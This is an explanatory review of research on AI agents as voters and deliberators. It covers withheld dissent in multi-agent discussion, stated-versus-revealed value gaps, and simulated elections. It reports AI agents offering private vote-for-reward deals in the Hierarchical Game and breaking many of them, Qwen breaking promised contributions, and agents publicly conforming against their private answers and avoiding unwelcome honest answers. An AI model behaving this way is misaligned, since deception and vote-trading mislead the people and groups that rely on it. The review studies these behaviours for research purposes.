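An agent that keeps its disagreement to itself also deprives the others of a reason to reconsider. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model this with three quantities:

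- c is the chance that an agent who privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is the chance that such an agent then adopts the majority's answer in private as well.
- γ is the net rate at which agents who see disagreement move to the correct answer.

Suppose that nearly everyone starts out wrong. The few agents with the correct answer can win over the rest only if open disagreement corrects people faster than silence converts dissenters:

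(1 − c)γ > ca

Solving for c gives the critical rate of withholding:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the critical rate is about 0.55. When 40% of dissenters hold back, the left side of the inequality is 0.36 and the right side is 0.20, so the correct minority grows. When 70% hold back, the sides are 0.18 and 0.35, and the minority dies out. If 10% of the agents that hold back adopt the majority's answer in private, the critical rate rises to 0.86. The correct minority can therefore survive even when many dissenters conform in public, as long as most of them keep their own answers in private.

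The researchers tested nine models on problems where each agent has some of the clues and only the combined clues reveal the answer. After each round, they asked each agent for its answer in a separate, private query. Telling agents to be honest made them withhold less, and telling them to value cohesion made them withhold more. Groups gained less from discussion the further withholding rose above the critical rate. The same pattern appeared in two of three other sets of problems.

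Mansuri and colleagues tested whether withholding caused the smaller gains by controlling it in four models. The benefit of discussion nearly disappeared when they made every dissenter state the majority's answer. When they instead made every dissenter voice its disagreement, only GPT-4o-mini's groups improved. The other three models already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private, so they had been withholding little dissent.

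The researchers' measure of withheld dissent also includes agents that changed their minds. For example, an agent might privately prefer B, see that most of the others chose A, and then answer A both in public and in private. The researchers count this as withheld dissent in which the agent adopted the majority's answer, although the majority may have persuaded it. If 60% of dissenters state the majority's answer in public and half of those also give it in private, only 30% of dissenters give different answers in public and in private.

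Models that reason before answering withheld less, but they more often adopted the majority's answer in private and mainly shared clues that supported their own choice. Discussion helped more when their reasoning was switched off. AI voters that debate openly could still fail in this way if each presents only the evidence for its favorite candidate.

### Vote deals in the Hierarchical Game

In the Hierarchical Game, the agents elect a manager every five rounds. The current manager defends its record, and all the candidates give campaign speeches and can send private offers to individual voters. In one message, a Claude agent promises to reward agents that cooperate and asks, "Can I count on your vote?" Each agent then casts one vote, and candidates may vote for themselves.

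Seyedin and colleagues traced some of these deals from the offer to the vote and the reward. Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%, and the researchers don't account for the remaining 10%. Since the vote comes before the reward, a manager can cheat only a voter that has already voted as agreed. If the categories don't overlap, voters voted as agreed in at least 51% of the deals, and managers gave the promised reward in about a third of those.

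A voter breaks a deal when it makes a private promise and then casts a ballot that contradicts it. The ballot alone doesn't show why. The voter may never have meant to keep the promise, may have received a better offer, or may have lost track of the deal in a long message history. Its "thinking" field could help distinguish these cases.

Agents offered deals more often when the manager received a salary of five tokens a round. Without the salary, only Claude and Qwen offered deals, at 20.0 and 12.0 per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). With it, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26.0, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also made offers. GPT-4o made none in either condition. The counts are approximate because the researchers didn't check their message categories against human judgment. One of Qwen's published "deal offers" proposes matching contributions to the common pool and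 doesn't mention a vote.

The agents also made public promises about how much they would contribute. The other workers saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had broken a promise. Qwen broke 13.3% of its explicit promises across all the experiments, about ten times the rate of any other model. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their promises when everyone could see the manager's punishments, and between 2.0% and 4.3% when the agents didn't know who had punished them. Differences this small could be due to chance.

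The campaigns rarely changed who was in charge. Managers lost 4 of 48 elections in groups that mixed models and none of 27 in groups with a single model. In all four losses, the job passed between Claude and Grok. The other managers didn't have unanimous support, but the opposing votes were split among several challengers.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that leadership changes only in mixed groups, but the evidence is weak. Even if managers in single-model groups had the same 8.3% chance of losing each election, they would have about a 10% chance of losing none of 27 elections.

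The study's main text gives five games for each set-up, but its appendix gives two to five. At four elections per game, the 48 mixed-group elections imply only two games for each of the six mixes. The models, which include GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than most of those in the off-the-record study. Newer models might keep more of their promises, or break them more skillfully.

### Persuasion, conformity, strategy or role-play

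Suppose an agent in the AgentElect village supports Julia at a public meeting and then votes for Kate. A good argument for Kate may have persuaded it after the meeting. It may have praised Julia only to conform with everyone else, or as a strategy, hoping that she would reward its support. Or it may be playing a role, if its prompt describes a loyal deputy who secretly dislikes Julia. Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change the experiment.

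| Explanation | What to change | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Ask for the public and private answers at the same moment | The gap disappears |
| Conformity | Hide the other agents' positions | The agent stops praising Julia |
| Strategy | Remove the reward for supporting Julia | The agent stops praising Julia |
| Role-play | Remove the character's secret opinion from the prompt | The agent no longer favors Kate in private |

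The off-the-record study largely rules out persuasion as the cause of its gaps, because each pair of answers follows the same conversation. It can't separate strategy from role-play as easily. The tenure decision and the coalition funding exist only in the characters' backgrounds, so a model that protects its funding is also playing its part convincingly. Researchers could delete the sentences about the characters' private inclinations while keeping those about the benefits of agreeing. If the gap remained, the deleted sentences couldn't be its only cause.

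Persuasion and conformity are harder to separate in *Phantom Consensus*. An agent may change its answer because a colleague's comment puts social pressure on it, or because the comment looks like evidence about the case. To test this, researchers could attribute the same comments to an earlier draft of the case file instead of to colleagues. If just as many agents changed their answers, the content of the comments would be a more likely cause than social pressure.

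Strategy is easiest to see in the Hierarchical Game, where the manager's salary adds to the agent's score. More models offered deals when the manager was paid. But every agent is prompted to maximize its own earnings, so one that trades votes for tokens may be following instructions. Running the same elections without that instruction would show whether the salary alone leads agents to trade votes.

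## Do a model's stated values predict its votes?

A model's stated values predict its votes only loosely, and how loosely depends heavily on how researchers ask. In one study, stated values matched choices weakly until models were allowed to give neutral answers to general questions, after which the match was fairly strong. Most of the evidence comes from moral dilemmas and choices between tasks. Only two of the studies below involve votes, one on Swiss referendums and one with models voting as real people.

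### Comparing two rankings

To measure the gap, researchers usually rank a model's values twice. They first ask general questions, such as whether fairness matters more than freedom, and rank the values by how often each one wins. Then they present concrete cases in which the options serve different values, and build a second ranking from the model's choices. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two:

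ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d(i)² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d(i) is the difference between the two ranks of value i. Like Kendall's tau, ρ runs from −1 to 1, and it is about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Suppose an AI voter ranks four values when asked, and its ballots imply a different order:

| Value | Stated rank | Rank from ballots | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | 1 | 3 | 4 |
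| Honesty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Prosperity | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Freedom | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48/60, or 0.2. If the two rankings had differed only in the order of fairness and honesty, ρ would be 0.8. Four values are too few for a reliable test, because a random order gives a ρ of 0.8 or more one time in six. With 16 values, chance produces a ρ above 0.5 or below −0.5 only about 5% of the time.

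### One principle at a time

Gu and colleagues, whose study introduced the nurse and engineer questions described earlier, don't rank values. They wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other matters, and paraphrased each one ten times to see how often a model endorsed a given principle. They then counted how often it followed that principle in concrete cases, and took the difference:

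D = |P(principle in concrete cases) − P(principle in general questions)|

A model that endorses pay by contribution in 90% of general answers but follows it in 50% of cases has a D of 0.4, the difference between the two rates. The average D was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reversed itself completely. The gap was smaller for equality and fairness, the category closest to politics, at 0.203 for GPT-4.1 and 0.248 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral replies to about 84% of the general questions. The abstract mentions four models, but the paper lists three.

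They also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It averaged 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini, which they interpret as a deeper change in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. But the divergence comes from the same counts of answers as D, and for the same D it is larger when the general answers were nearly unanimous. D is 0.4 for both a fall from 90% to 50% and a fall from 70% to 30%, but the divergence is 0.51 for the first and 0.34 for the second. GPT-4.1's higher average may only mean that it answered the general questions more consistently.

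Some of the deviations aren't contradictions either. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it steered a car into one person to save five pedestrians. It refused to swerve when the car would hit two people instead of one. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but the general question was only about sacrificing one life.

Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which concerns a belief about people rather than a value. In the concrete cases, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when it played Peter and the richer one when it played Kate. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender, the only thing the researchers had changed.

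### Room for neutral answers

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answer options themselves create part of the gap between a model's stated and revealed values. It ranked 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, for each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, each model compared the values in pairs, with five wordings of the question. For the revealed ranking, it chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. The values listed as supporting an action gained points when the model chose that action and lost points when it chose the other.

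In some conditions, the model could also answer that the two options were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| General questions | Concrete cases | Correlation between the rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher in general |
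| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama-3.1-405B, allowing neutral answers to the general questions raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Without a neutral option, a model with no settled view on privacy versus creativity must still pick one, and its pick may depend on the wording. Removing such answers leaves the comparisons where the model has a clearer preference.

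Dropping neutral answers sometimes leaves very few for ranking a model's values. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the general questions. Each model answered about 1,200 of them, so a model that was neutral 95% of the time would have its 16 values ranked on about 60 answers. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time.

The low correlations in the last row have a similar cause. One group of Mistral models gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas, so the revealed ranking depended on a few choices. Those choices probably came from unusually clear cases, which are weak evidence of how a model weighs closely matched values. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that the model acts against its values.

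The answer options affected which models looked consistent. More capable models tended to have higher correlations when only the general questions allowed neutral answers (ρ = 0.58 across 16 models), but capability had no clear relationship with these correlations in the other two conditions.

An election without an abstain option resembles the forced dilemmas. To predict its result from stated values, researchers should allow neutral answers to the general questions and use the preferences that models still state. An abstain option may change who decides the election. Suppose 50 voters run on a model that always votes and 50 run on one that abstains 98% of the time. The second group would cast about one ballot, so the result would almost entirely reflect the first model's preferences. Researchers should therefore report each model's turnout separately.

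Saying "it depends" about a dilemma also isn't quite the same as abstaining, because a voter that abstains gives up its influence on the result. A model might choose a side if the prompt pointed this out.

### Reminding a model of its values

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make each model's choices match its stated ranking of 16 values. They put the full ranking in the model's instructions and told it to choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. This rarely helped. A few small models, such as Ministral-3B, improved modestly, while the Claude models' choices moved further from their stated rankings.

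Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly wouldn't have reached a correlation of 1. Under the instruction, only the top value on each side matters, but the scoring credits every value that supports the chosen action. If creativity often supports the same action as truthfulness, it will rise in the revealed ranking even if the model puts it last. This limits how much a reminder can help, but it doesn't explain why some correlations fell.

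The number of values probably matters. Mahajan and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' finding that similar prompts improved the match by about 23% for a set of three values and about 4% for a set of six. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked four models to pick the action that best expressed a single given value, and the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when they had to play a person who held the value, which is closer to what a persona voter does. A reminder might work better in an election if it named only the one or two values on which the platforms differ.

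### From questionnaire to referendum

The closest test of whether stated values predict votes comes from Switzerland, where citizens vote on several national proposals a year. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a policy questionnaire that Swiss candidates also fill in. Nine leading models then voted on 48 Swiss referendums held from 2021 to 2026, and eight of the models answered often enough to analyze.

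The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most of them agreed more with center and center-right parties on the referendums. For each model, Barmettler correlated the parties' left-right positions with the model's agreement with them. The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire, meaning that the models tended to agree less with parties further to the right, and +0.34 on the referendums.

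A model's position on the questionnaire also didn't predict whether its votes leaned left or right (ρ = −0.25). But with only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The whole group's shift towards the center is stronger evidence of a gap between stated values and votes.

Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but reject specific proposals for change. Left-wing parties support change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will look more centrist whatever its values. Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 40, and each rejected progressive proposals about as often as conservative ones.

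But how often Mistral voted Yes depended on the language. It voted Yes on 17% of the proposals in German, while in Romansh it refused to answer 42% of them and voted Yes on 82% of the rest. Llama 4 Maverick voted Yes on 54% in French and 94% in Italian. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the proposals.

Models may also have remembered the results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the real outcome in 47 of 48 cases, including 12 of the 13 closest. Barmettler argues that memory couldn't explain the shift to the center, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party a vote agrees with. But if the centrist parties were usually on the winning side, a model that voted for the results it remembered would usually agree with them. The models matched outcomes about as often in referendums held after their release, but this comparison used as few as eight votes per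 model.

These voters had no abstain option, but some refused to answer, and how often they refused can depend on how much they got to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer on 98% of the proposals when it saw only a short German summary and on 13% when it saw the full official booklet.

### Choices that lead to work

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that the concrete cases in Gu and colleagues' study are hypothetical, because nothing happens to the model after it chooses. In their own study, 20 models from ten companies had to carry out the tasks they picked. The models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work.

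They tended to avoid tedious tasks such as sorting words, and nearly always preferred questions that invited the reflective essays they write when left to themselves. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers expressed each preference as a score R, as in chess ratings, where

P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400))

Questions scored 310 points lower when the honest answer was unwelcome, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise equal one only about 14% of the time. A model might well say it values honesty if asked in general terms, but the study didn't test this.

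The order of the options also affected the models' choices between professional tasks. Llama 3.3 70B favored the task listed first by the equivalent of 964 points, enough to pick the first of two equally attractive tasks more than 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the second. The researchers randomized the order and removed this effect from the scores.

Having to do the work makes the choice less hypothetical, although it is unclear whether a tedious task is a burden to a model. A preference can also predict choices without affecting anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, including policies, and built a ranking for each model. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices between pairs, and 92% of those between policies.

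The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition in which the winning entry would supposedly fund one of these outcomes. Judges preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the models were told to make an effort, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, so they could detect improvements. An AI voter might likewise choose a policy reliably on a ballot but do nothing extra to bring it about. The AgentElect villagers who elected Julia and then supported a larger catch than she had proposed may be an example.

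### Electorates built from several models

The preferences that Wang and colleagues found suggest that building an electorate from several companies' models would widen its range of opinion less than the number of companies implies. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for types of question and 0.53 for sectors of professional work. More capable models tended to have similar preferences, so an electorate of only the leading models might be especially uniform.

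Correlated voters add less information than independent ones. If every pair of n voters has the same correlation r between their votes, their average is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. With 20 voters and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about two. The correlations above concern rankings of tasks, so they can't simply go into this formula, and models that agree about tedious work may still disagree about taxes. Developers would need to measure the correlation on the ballots themselves.

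Huang and colleagues found even closer agreement about values. Ten American and Chinese models chose between actions in 3,000 situations based on Reddit posts. The researchers profiled each model by how often it chose actions that expressed each of ten values, and the profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more. Correlations between individual people's profiles ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

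The options may have caused some of this agreement. Two language models wrote them, and the sensible ones may often have expressed the same few values. The average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the models' profile, which fits that explanation. People's profiles would also vary more than the models' because each person answered only about 110 questions, while most models answered all 15,000. Two models with the same profile can still disagree about individual cases, just as two voters who both care about security can choose different parties.

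### Simple and complex ballots

A voter's choices can also change with the form of the ballot. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026) created more than 50,000 AI voters based on real people and ran 363 simulated elections. They based these elections on only three real settings, varying the models, ballots, counting rules and amounts of personal detail. The stated values in this study belong to the people the models were playing.

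| Setting | Options | AI ballot matched the person's | Random match, single choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% | 50% |
| Survey on city projects in Aarau, Switzerland | 5 | 28.0% | 20% |
| Actual vote on city projects in Aarau | 33 | 5.7% | 3% |

The match rate fell sharply as the number of options grew, but so did the chance of matching by luck. The last column shows how often a random pick would match on a ballot where the voter picks one option. The city figures average several kinds of ballot, so the comparison is approximate. Complex ballots alone can't explain the drop, because the settings also differ in subject and in what the models knew about each person. The task is much easier when a model is told that someone is a conservative Republican than when it must guess whether she wants a new playground.

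Specific preferences were more useful than general political interests. Leaving out the kinds of project a person favored reduced the match by 18.1%, the largest drop, while leaving out their political interests reduced it by 3.5%.

Majumdar and colleagues also compared each AI voter's ballots across formats, in which voters chose one project, approved several, or gave projects points or scores. Depending on the model, an AI voter's preferences between pairs of projects matched across formats 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 97.1% for people. The human figure is probably too high. In the actual vote, people filled in only a point ballot, and the researchers derived the other two from it, so the three were bound to agree. The survey is a fairer comparison because people completed each format themselves. The older *LLM Voting* experiment, in which students also used several formats, also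 found people more consistent than models.

The AI voters matched people more closely on which projects won than on individual ballots, especially under the method of equal shares. This method divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each voter's share only on projects that voter supported. Cheap projects need few supporters, so many of them win even when the ballots change. A similar list of winners is therefore weak evidence that the AI voters shared people's priorities.

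### Insincerity, instability or bad questions

Flawed questions cause part of the gap. In *Mind the Gap*, the correlations rose and collapsed when only the answer options changed. In Gu and colleagues' study, several apparent contradictions arise because the general questions don't match the concrete cases.

Preferences can also be unstable, as Mistral's votes in German and Romansh suggest, but unstable preferences aren't necessarily random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a single ranking can average several coherent orderings. Suppose a model ranks fairness, honesty and freedom in that order half the time, and in the reverse order the other half. All three have an average rank of 2, so the model looks indifferent even though it always has a preference. If a ballot brings out one of the orderings, the model's vote will seem to contradict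 its average ranking.

A model may also have fairly stable preferences but describe them badly. Freedman and Toni had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages that differed on four attributes. A simple formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80.4% of its new ones, but the attribute the model named as most important matched the formula's top attribute only 61.0% of the time. For policies, the figures were 83.2% and 69.7%. Some mismatches could be due to errors in the formula, especially when two attributes mattered about equally.

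The type of choice also matters. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the final round of economic games, when they no longer had to plan ahead. The most consistent mismatch between the predictions and the choices was in how much money the model ended up with. Mismatches in the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment varied with the game and the model.

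None of these studies gives good evidence of insincerity, which would require a model to favor one value while professing another. People show a similar gap between their stated values and their choices. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the two for people and 0.32 for models. A gap of this size isn't by itself a sign of deception, but it doesn't show that the models are sincere either, since people also give answers that make them look good.

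Suppose an AI voter ranks equality above prosperity when asked, then votes for the platform that promises more growth. Researchers could repeat the question with a neutral option. If the voter now answers "it depends", the mismatch probably arose because the original question forced a choice. If its vote changes when they translate the platforms or reorder the list, its preference is unstable. They should also check that the platforms differ only on equality and prosperity, because the voter may have chosen its platform for another reason. Insincerity becomes a more plausible explanation if the mismatch remains after these checks and the voter stops ranking equality first once it is told that nobody else will see its answer.

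## Do simulated voters' rationales explain human elections?

Simulated voters' rationales don't yet explain human elections, even when the simulated result is right. Several simulations have predicted the real winner, but researchers have rarely compared an agent's reasons with those of the person it simulates. Most of the evidence comes from simulations of real elections and parliamentary votes, though the closest comparison of individual reasons comes from a survey about sunscreen.

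Researchers give each agent a realistic persona and information about the candidates. If the agents' combined votes match the real outcome, the argument goes, the agents probably decided much as people did, so their rationales show why people voted that way. FlockVote promotes its agents on this basis as an alternative to statistical models, which can predict a vote without explaining it. *ScioMind* (2026) uses simulated voters to reconstruct the 2024 US election and finds that economic stress dominated, though it calls the reconstruction exploratory.

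Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting decisions, writing plausible rationales for them, and explaining them. A correct result is evidence that a model can predict decisions, and convincing prose is evidence that it can write rationales. To show that a model explains decisions, researchers need evidence that its reasons correspond to whatever produced those decisions.

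### Seven swing states

FlockVote ran 1,000 agents in each of seven swing states, giving each agent a race, sex, age, occupation, industry, education and religion. Its main model was a version of Qwen-Max from April 2024. In the simulation, Trump won six of the states and lost Nevada by 0.17 percentage points. In the actual election, he won all seven, including Nevada by about three points.

Picking the winner of each state is a weak test because Trump won all seven. Six other models in FlockVote's appendix gave him every state, a better score than the main model's. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, gave him more than 71% of the vote in each. A September 2024 version of Qwen-Max gave him only two. FlockVote calls the choice of the April version "fortuitous", and a result that depends on a lucky choice of model is poor evidence that the agents reasoned like American voters.

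FlockVote made a word cloud of the reasons agents gave for their votes in Pennsylvania. "Economic", "abortion", "inflation" and "immigration" were prominent, which FlockVote interprets as confirmation that the agents weighed the candidates' policies. But the prompt covers only the economy, immigration and abortion, and includes an instruction to use only this information and the agent's profile. The word cloud was therefore very unlikely to show that any other issue mattered.

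The prompt also suggests which voters will like each policy. For example, it describes Harris's support for abortion rights as possibly "more appealing to liberals". FlockVote tried eight versions of the policy text in Pennsylvania, and Harris won under five of them. Two versions differ only in whether they include these hints, and Trump got 40.5% with them and 29.9% without. This change removed information that affected the votes, though FlockVote treats all eight versions as neutral rewordings.

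FlockVote also interviewed three agents after they had voted. One, a white construction worker who put his chance of voting for Trump at 65%, cited the economy and security, which he called "typically important to those in my demographic and industry". His answer describes what such a man is supposed to think, which is roughly what the prompt asked the model to work out.

Some votes in FlockVote depended on the order of the candidates' names in the answer format. For one simulated voter, an elderly woman in Pennsylvania, the model wrote the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in that order whichever name came first. The 0.5 therefore went to Harris when Trump was listed first, and to Trump when Harris was listed first. A rationale based on policy could have sounded convincing in either case. The paper gives three examples of such "swing agents" but no count.

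### Leakage from training data

A simulation can also get the right result because that result was in the model's training data. FlockVote argues that using the 2024 election prevents this. That is probably true for its main model, which dates from about six months before the vote, but not for models trained since the election, whose training data will include many accounts of Trump's victory.

A model whose training data excludes an election's result has still been trained on how men, graduates and Protestants voted in 2016 and 2020. It can apply those patterns without using any candidate's policies. This is reasonable for a forecast but a problem for the explanation, because the agent may cite the policies in its prompt as the reasons for a vote it based on its demographic profile.

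Researchers can also let known results influence the design. FlockVote kept education in the voter profiles because adding it made a simulation of the 2020 election produce the correct winner in Wisconsin. It kept religion partly because this brought the results closer to polls from September 2024. The paper appeared a year after the 2024 election and doesn't mention choosing a final model and prompt before the result was known.

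### The Makerfield by-election

The by-election in Makerfield, Greater Manchester, on June 18, 2026, was a cleaner test. Researchers at the University of Salford and University College London ran their simulation on the day of the vote. Reskilled's *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs* (2026) reported the main results after the polls closed but before anyone knew the winner.

The researchers built a synthetic electorate of 42,265 voters from census figures on age, sex, ethnicity and household deprivation. Each model received a one-line persona for each voter, a one-page briefing and the 14 candidates in random order. University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026) reports that four of the six models predicted that Reform UK's Robert Kenyon would win, with Reform's share ranging from 38.5% to 80.5% across the models. Labour's Andy Burnham won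 the actual by-election with 54.8% to Kenyon's 34.5%, according to UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Makerfield on 18 June 2026* (2026).

Two of the six models, both versions of Claude, simulated only 1% of the electorate because of the cost. Of the four that simulated the full electorate, only GPT-5.4-mini elected Burnham. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put the Green candidate ahead of him, although she won 0.7% of the real vote. That afternoon, the prediction market Polymarket gave Burnham a 94% chance.

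Neither Reskilled nor University of Salford mentions collecting rationales. The researchers asked the agents only to vote, with reasoning effort set to minimal, so Makerfield is a test of their votes but not of their reasons. The researchers, rather than the agents, attribute the models' errors to Burnham's personal standing, tactical voting against Reform and the arrival of a new party, Restore Britain.

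Rationales would probably have missed some of these factors. Restore Britain was founded in February 2026, and Reskilled attributes the party's poor showing in the simulation to the models' knowledge cutoffs. An election recent enough to rule out leakage may therefore be decided by events the model has never read about. The personas also had little detail. James Ransom, the study's lead author, said that "a synthetic electorate built from demographics alone votes its stereotypes".

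Other tests also give little reason to expect simulations to match election results. PoliticalSim identified the largest party in only 4 of 28 simulations of real countries. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) covers 14 races and finds that synthetic data typically missed the winning margin by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

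### Korea's moderate voters

Kang found a strong progressive bias in simulated Korean elections. In early runs, 97% of moderate agents voted for progressive candidates. Moderates made up 48% of the electorate, so a conservative had almost no chance of winning.

Kang made four changes to the prompts:

- Conservative and progressive personas named the parties they leaned towards.
- Moderate personas had a history of voting for both camps and were about equally likely to choose either.
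- The model had to judge as the voter in the profile and not as an AI.
- The voting instructions told agents to follow their political orientation.

These changes reduced the bias without removing it. Across five elections and two models, an average of 82% of moderates voted progressive with a plain prompt and 59% with the full one. The average error in a candidate's vote share fell from 36.8 percentage points to 7.1. With the full prompt, the share of moderates voting progressive still ranged from 28% to 95%, depending on the model and the election, although Kang writes in one place that they split about evenly.

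The plain prompt and the full prompt each picked the right winner in seven of ten runs. Kang calls the plain prompt "right for the wrong reason" because it predicted huge progressive victories in elections that progressives happened to win. The full prompt was better, but checking only the winners would not have shown this.

The corrected votes are also hard to use to explain human elections, because moderate agents that cite a candidate's record may be repeating their personas, and an even split between the camps may also come from the prompt.

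Ahn Cheol-soo won 21.4% of the real vote in 2017 but 0.9% in Kang's main simulation. Kang then listed him first, described his pledges in more detail and presented the election as a three-way contest. Ahn's share rose to 18.8%, although the simulated electorate was the same. The simulated voters' rationales would presumably now include many more reasons to support Ahn, even though the real voters' reasons had not changed.

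### Reasoning before the vote in the European Parliament

Simulations of Members of the European Parliament are easier to check than simulations of ordinary voters because many of the members' votes are public. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had four models play 710 members in 47 votes from 2024. Each model read a short profile of the member and anonymized speeches from the debate. It then voted for, voted against or abstained, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning.

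The researchers measured accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which combines how often the model's predictions of each type of vote were right with the share of real votes of that type it correctly predicted. A perfect score is 1, and always predicting a vote in favor scores 0.666. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 0.793 when it reasoned first and 0.772 when it didn't. Two other models also improved, while the smallest Qwen model got slightly worse. By contrast, in the Zurich experiment by Yang and colleagues, reasoning beforehand didn't bring the agents' votes closer to the students'.

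If a model predicts a politician's vote better after writing out its reasoning, the reasoning was useful to the model, but the politician may have had different reasons. Kreutner and colleagues found that the model wrote plausible arguments, with details from a politician's own life, for positions the politician had not taken. They also warn against treating the reasoning as a record of how the model decided.

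Independent evidence does support one part of the reasoning, its emphasis on national party. Given full profiles, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned the member's national party in 51% of its reasoning texts and the member's age in almost none. When the researchers supplied only the name and national party, the score was 0.722, nearly as high as the 0.728 for the full profile. Political scientists also regard the national party as the strongest influence on these votes. The reasoning texts therefore identified an important factor, though they can't explain why the party took its position.

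The arguments in the debate mattered much less. Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite, and Llama-3.1-70B's score without reasoning fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. Simulated members of the far left and far right changed their votes more often than those of the center and center left, who hardly changed theirs. If one of those centrist agents cited an argument from the debate, a reader would have good reason to doubt that it had decided the agent's vote.

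The best model almost never predicted abstentions, which made up about 6% of the real votes. The Qwen models predicted more abstentions, but most of those predictions were wrong. Members may abstain when their national party and their European group disagree, or because they belong to the opposition and can do so with little risk. These motives are largely missing from a simulation in which agents face no consequences for defying their group.

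### Right totals from wrong votes

Errors in individual simulated votes can cancel out in the total. Suppose 100 people choose between two candidates, A and B, and a simulation has one agent for each person.

| Group | Real votes for A | Simulated votes for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 younger voters | 20 | 35 |
| 50 older voters | 32 | 17 |
| Total | 52 | 52 |

The total is exactly right, but at least 15 agents in each group voted differently from the person they represented. In general, the error in the total is

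E = Σ w(g) e(g)

where w(g) is a group's share of the electorate and e(g) is the error in that group's vote share. Here it is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 30 = 0.

A simulated election can predict the right winner while the agents' rationales give the wrong reasons. Suppose candidate A won the real election because older voters trusted A on pensions, but won the simulation because younger agents liked A's climate policy. A campaign that relied on the rationales would be wrong about which voters and issues decided the election. Even if the simulation predicted every individual vote correctly, an agent could still choose A because of climate policy when the person it represents chose A because of pensions.

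Real simulations contain similar errors. In Kang's runs for the 2025 Korean election, Qwen3 gave the progressive Lee Jae-myung 61.3% and EXAONE gave him 41.6%. Their average is about 51.5%, close to his actual 49.4%, but neither simulated electorate was realistic. For the 2022 election, Qwen3's average error was only 2.1 points. Exit polls showed a 24.9-point gap in support for the winner between men and women in their twenties, but the best simulations produced gaps of only 6.0 to 6.8 points. Someone reading their rationales would probably conclude that gender politics mattered far less than it did.

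In Makerfield, GPT-5.4-mini came close to the real gap between the two main parties, Labour and Reform. This suggests that the lowest Reform estimate, 38.5%, was its own. If so, it overestimated Labour by 5.9 points and Reform by 4.0, and these errors mostly cancel when one share is subtracted from the other.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) compared agents with real respondents one by one, using survey data from three US presidential elections and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B as the voters. Individual accuracy was around 85%, but the error in a group's vote share reached 10 points or more. For example, 85% accuracy in a group of 200 means 30 wrong votes. If 25 of them go to one party and 5 to the other, the first party's share is 10 points too high.

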